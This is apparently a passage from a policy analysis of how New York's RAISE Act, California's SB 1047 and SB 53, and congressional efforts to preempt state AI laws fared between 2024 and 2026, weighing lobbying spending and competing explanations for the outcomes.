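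Both sides therefore focused on Hochul. Technology companies, investors and their trade groups asked her to veto or rewrite the bill. In November Leading the Future, the industry-funded super PAC, announced that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. In December more than 150 parents, organized with child-safety advocates, asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. On December 11 President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Hochul announced her agreement with the sponsors just over a week later.

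Hochul's version dropped the ban, in the bill the legislature had passed, on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The earlier bill's main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, while the final law uses annual revenue as the threshold. But the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's, and gained an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

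Hochul's office said the law built on California's framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the New York law and repeated that they wanted a federal one. Without SB 53, Hochul would have had no enacted text to copy, and companies would not already have accepted comparable rules. The California campaign probably helped New York's bill survive but also helped weaken it. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how many of the cuts came from company lobbyists and how many from a governor who wanted the two states' laws to match.

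### Congress and state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Supporters of AI rules tried to stop the moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that House Republicans added to a large budget bill in May 2025. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated that version of the bill.

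Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, led a coalition of 77 organizations that asked congressional leaders to reject the ban. In June it joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and other groups in a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. The organizers stressed sexual deepfakes, AI companions for children and consumer privacy, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). Catastrophic risk was a minor theme, though the ban would have blocked AI-risk laws too.

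They also argued on procedural grounds that a ban on state laws does not belong in a budget. Senate rules let a simple majority pass a budget bill but allow senators to challenge provisions that have little to do with spending. The Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

State officials formed a separate bloc of opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium in May. About 260 state legislators signed one in June, and 17 Republican governors did so days before the Senate vote. The governors' opposition was especially awkward for Senate Republicans, who could not dismiss the governors as Democrats or anti-technology activists.

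Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. She said it could let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives, and that Congress should first pass federal protections. Tennessee had already passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She then co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate approved 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

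The vote exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed and the result was clear. A more informative count would be how many Republicans would have voted against a moratorium that Blackburn still supported, but nobody took that count. As few as four could have been enough to defeat it, because Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie.

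Republican leaders tried again in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A draft executive order against those laws leaked the same week, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and Trump signed the order on December 11.

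The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and set up a task force to sue them. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. An order cannot repeal a state law, but the pressure may have influenced Colorado. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law reluctantly, so he may have wanted a weaker one anyway.

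The next attempt was bipartisan. In late May 2026, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were preparing a bill, the Tech Oversight Project led more than 40 child-safety, labor, environmental and watchdog groups in urging Trahan to reject any deal that overrode state AI laws. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that included a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

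On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast. They warned that companies would use the provision to get state laws struck down in court. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI-risk bill had died after the White House opposed it. A week after the letter, he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%.

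When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July, they had replaced the freeze with narrower preemption. Trahan's office credited Public Knowledge, but within about six weeks she had also heard from the 40 groups, her own party and the state lawmakers, any of whom could have prompted the change.

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, which leaves companies that want one national rule with less to gain from the bill. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end debate on most bills. Trahan's office published praise for the July version from nine groups, but the technology trade association CCIA, which campaigns for a national standard,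 was not among them, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What lobbying disclosures show

Official filings do not show how much either side spent on any of these bills. In California, an organization that employs lobbyists reports its total payments for each quarter and lists the bills it worked on, but does not divide the money among them. Federal reports are much the same.

All interests together spent nearly $168 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, a record for a single quarter, according to CalMatters (2024). SB 1047 passed and Newsom vetoed it in that quarter. Google spent the most, $10.7 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But Google was also fighting a bill to make technology platforms pay news publishers, and LAist reported that much of its money went to groups that ran advertisements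 against that bill and a similar one. Most of the $10.7 million was therefore not spent on SB 1047.

Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills* found that four trade groups together reported about $500,000 in lobbying in the first half of 2025, before the busiest months of the session. In Washington, lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the fourth quarter, when Scalise considered using the defense bill, they received $37.2 million, 38% more than a year earlier.

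| Period | Who reported or received the money | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Google | $10.7 million | All California bills | Bloomberg Government |
| July to September 2024 | Amazon | Over $918,000 | All California bills | LAist |
| July to September 2024 | Meta | Nearly $366,000 | All California bills | LAist |
| January to June 2025 | Chamber of Progress and TechNet | Nearly $200,000 each | All California bills | Tech Policy Press |
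| January to June 2025 | CCIA | $60,000 | All California bills | Tech Policy Press |
| January to June 2025 | American Innovators Network | $40,000 | All California bills | Tech Policy Press |
| All of 2025 | Federal lobbyists | Almost $130 million | AI work of every kind | Bloomberg Government |

These published tallies mostly cover companies and trade groups, and give no comparable figures for the sponsors of SB 1047 or SB 53. The federal total combines spending by companies that disagreed with one another, such as Anthropic, which supported SB 53. It also covers AI issues such as chip exports, government contracts and copyright, so some of the $130 million had nothing to do with state laws.

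These totals leave out some spending. Andreessen Horowitz's form letter and the parents' letter to Hochul cost little and may have mattered more than a month of lobbying. A company can also gain influence by hiring the right person. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*. The lobbyist's salary doesn't measure the value of that hire.

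### Which explanation fits which outcome

Campaigners usually explain these results by constituent pressure, the breadth of a coalition, opposition from other officials or company consent. The table shows how well each explanation fits.

| Explanation | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, signed after cuts | Moratorium, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent pressure | Poor fit | Unknown | Poor fit with the cuts | Good fit |
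| Coalition breadth | Poor fit, unless opponents' breadth counts | Weak fit | Weak fit | Good fit |
| Rival officials | Good fit | Fits, since no strong bloc opposed it | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Company consent | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit |

Constituent pressure best explains the moratorium's defeat. The public mostly opposed the moratorium, 60,000 people signed a petition, and almost every senator voted to remove it. But Congress kept returning to preemption after that vote, so the pressure did not deter preemption's supporters for long. Most polls also showed public support for SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. A governor with presidential ambitions and hundreds of bills to consider may feel less pressure than a senator, but no legislator or governor has published how many messages they received about any of these bills, so nobody can compare the pressure on them.

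Only some kinds of broad coalition help a campaign. The sponsors of SB 1047 had the support of unions, actors, scientists and women's groups, and still lost. Unlike them, the coalition against the moratorium also had a cause that Republicans could join for their own reasons, including states' rights and protecting children. SB 53 succeeded with much the same allies as SB 1047, so breadth was not decisive for the two California bills.

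Officials influence each other partly because each has a position to protect. Attorneys general and governors would have lost powers under the moratorium, and members of Congress from Silicon Valley gave Newsom, a fellow Democrat, cover for his veto. The RAISE Act is the exception, because Hochul signed it days after Trump had ordered his lawyers to challenge such laws. They belong to different parties, so his opposition may even have made signing easier. Influence by officials also stops being a useful explanation if it includes the governor's own decision to sign or veto a bill, because saying that Newsom decided the fate of SB 1047 doesn't explain why he vetoed it.

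Company consent could explain the outcomes of all three state bills. Most large developers opposed SB 1047 and it failed, while some accepted SB 53 and the final RAISE Act and both became law. But companies accepted those two laws after legislators had removed provisions they disliked, so the changes may explain their consent. A company that expects a bill to pass also gains little by opposing it to the end, and may prefer to praise the law and ask Congress for an easier one. Meta approved of SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, so its approval cannot have caused him to sign.

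The moratorium's failure counts against the company-consent explanation, because much of the industry wanted the moratorium. Only a weaker version of the explanation survives, that companies can often stop or soften a new rule but cannot easily get Congress to abolish existing ones. This would fit a general advantage for whoever defends current law. The industry had to defeat SB 1047 at only one of several stages, and opponents of the moratorium needed only a few Republican senators to break with their leaders.

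### Why four cases cannot settle it

Several explanations often fit the same outcome. Voters, advocacy groups, attorneys general and Republican governors all opposed the moratorium in the same few weeks. To learn which of them mattered, a researcher would need to compare it with a similar measure that the governors opposed and the public ignored, or the reverse.

Coincidence is also a serious possibility. An irrelevant factor that is equally likely to be present or absent in each campaign has a 1 in 16 chance (0.5^4) of matching all four outcomes. With four such independent factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (15/16)^4, or about 23%. The real chance is higher, because an analyst can decide after the fact what counts as a broad coalition, or whether the weakened RAISE Act was a win.

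The campaigns also influenced one another. SB 53 was a response to the veto of SB 1047, New York borrowed from SB 53, and supporters of preemption pointed to these state laws as the reason for a national standard. Companies, sponsors and one of the governors learned from earlier campaigns. Because the four campaigns are linked, they provide less evidence than independent ones would.

Two other bills show that the pattern depends on which bills are compared. In Connecticut, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, though he had helped stop a similar bill in 2024 by threatening a veto. In Utah, the White House's letter helped stop Fiefia's bill. The Connecticut case is evidence against company consent as the explanation, at least if a trade association speaks for its members, while the Utah case supports the influence of rival officials. Adding both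 bills to the table would make the influence of rival officials look like a stronger explanation, but a different pair might have favored another one.

Researchers could make a larger comparison by drawing a random sample of the 1,134 AI bills that CCIA counted as introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. They could record who supported and opposed each bill before the final vote, then check which factors predicted passage. Few of the sampled bills would be AI-risk bills, and researchers would still have to guess what happened in private meetings. But the sample would include the many bills that failed without a fight, which campaigners rarely write about.
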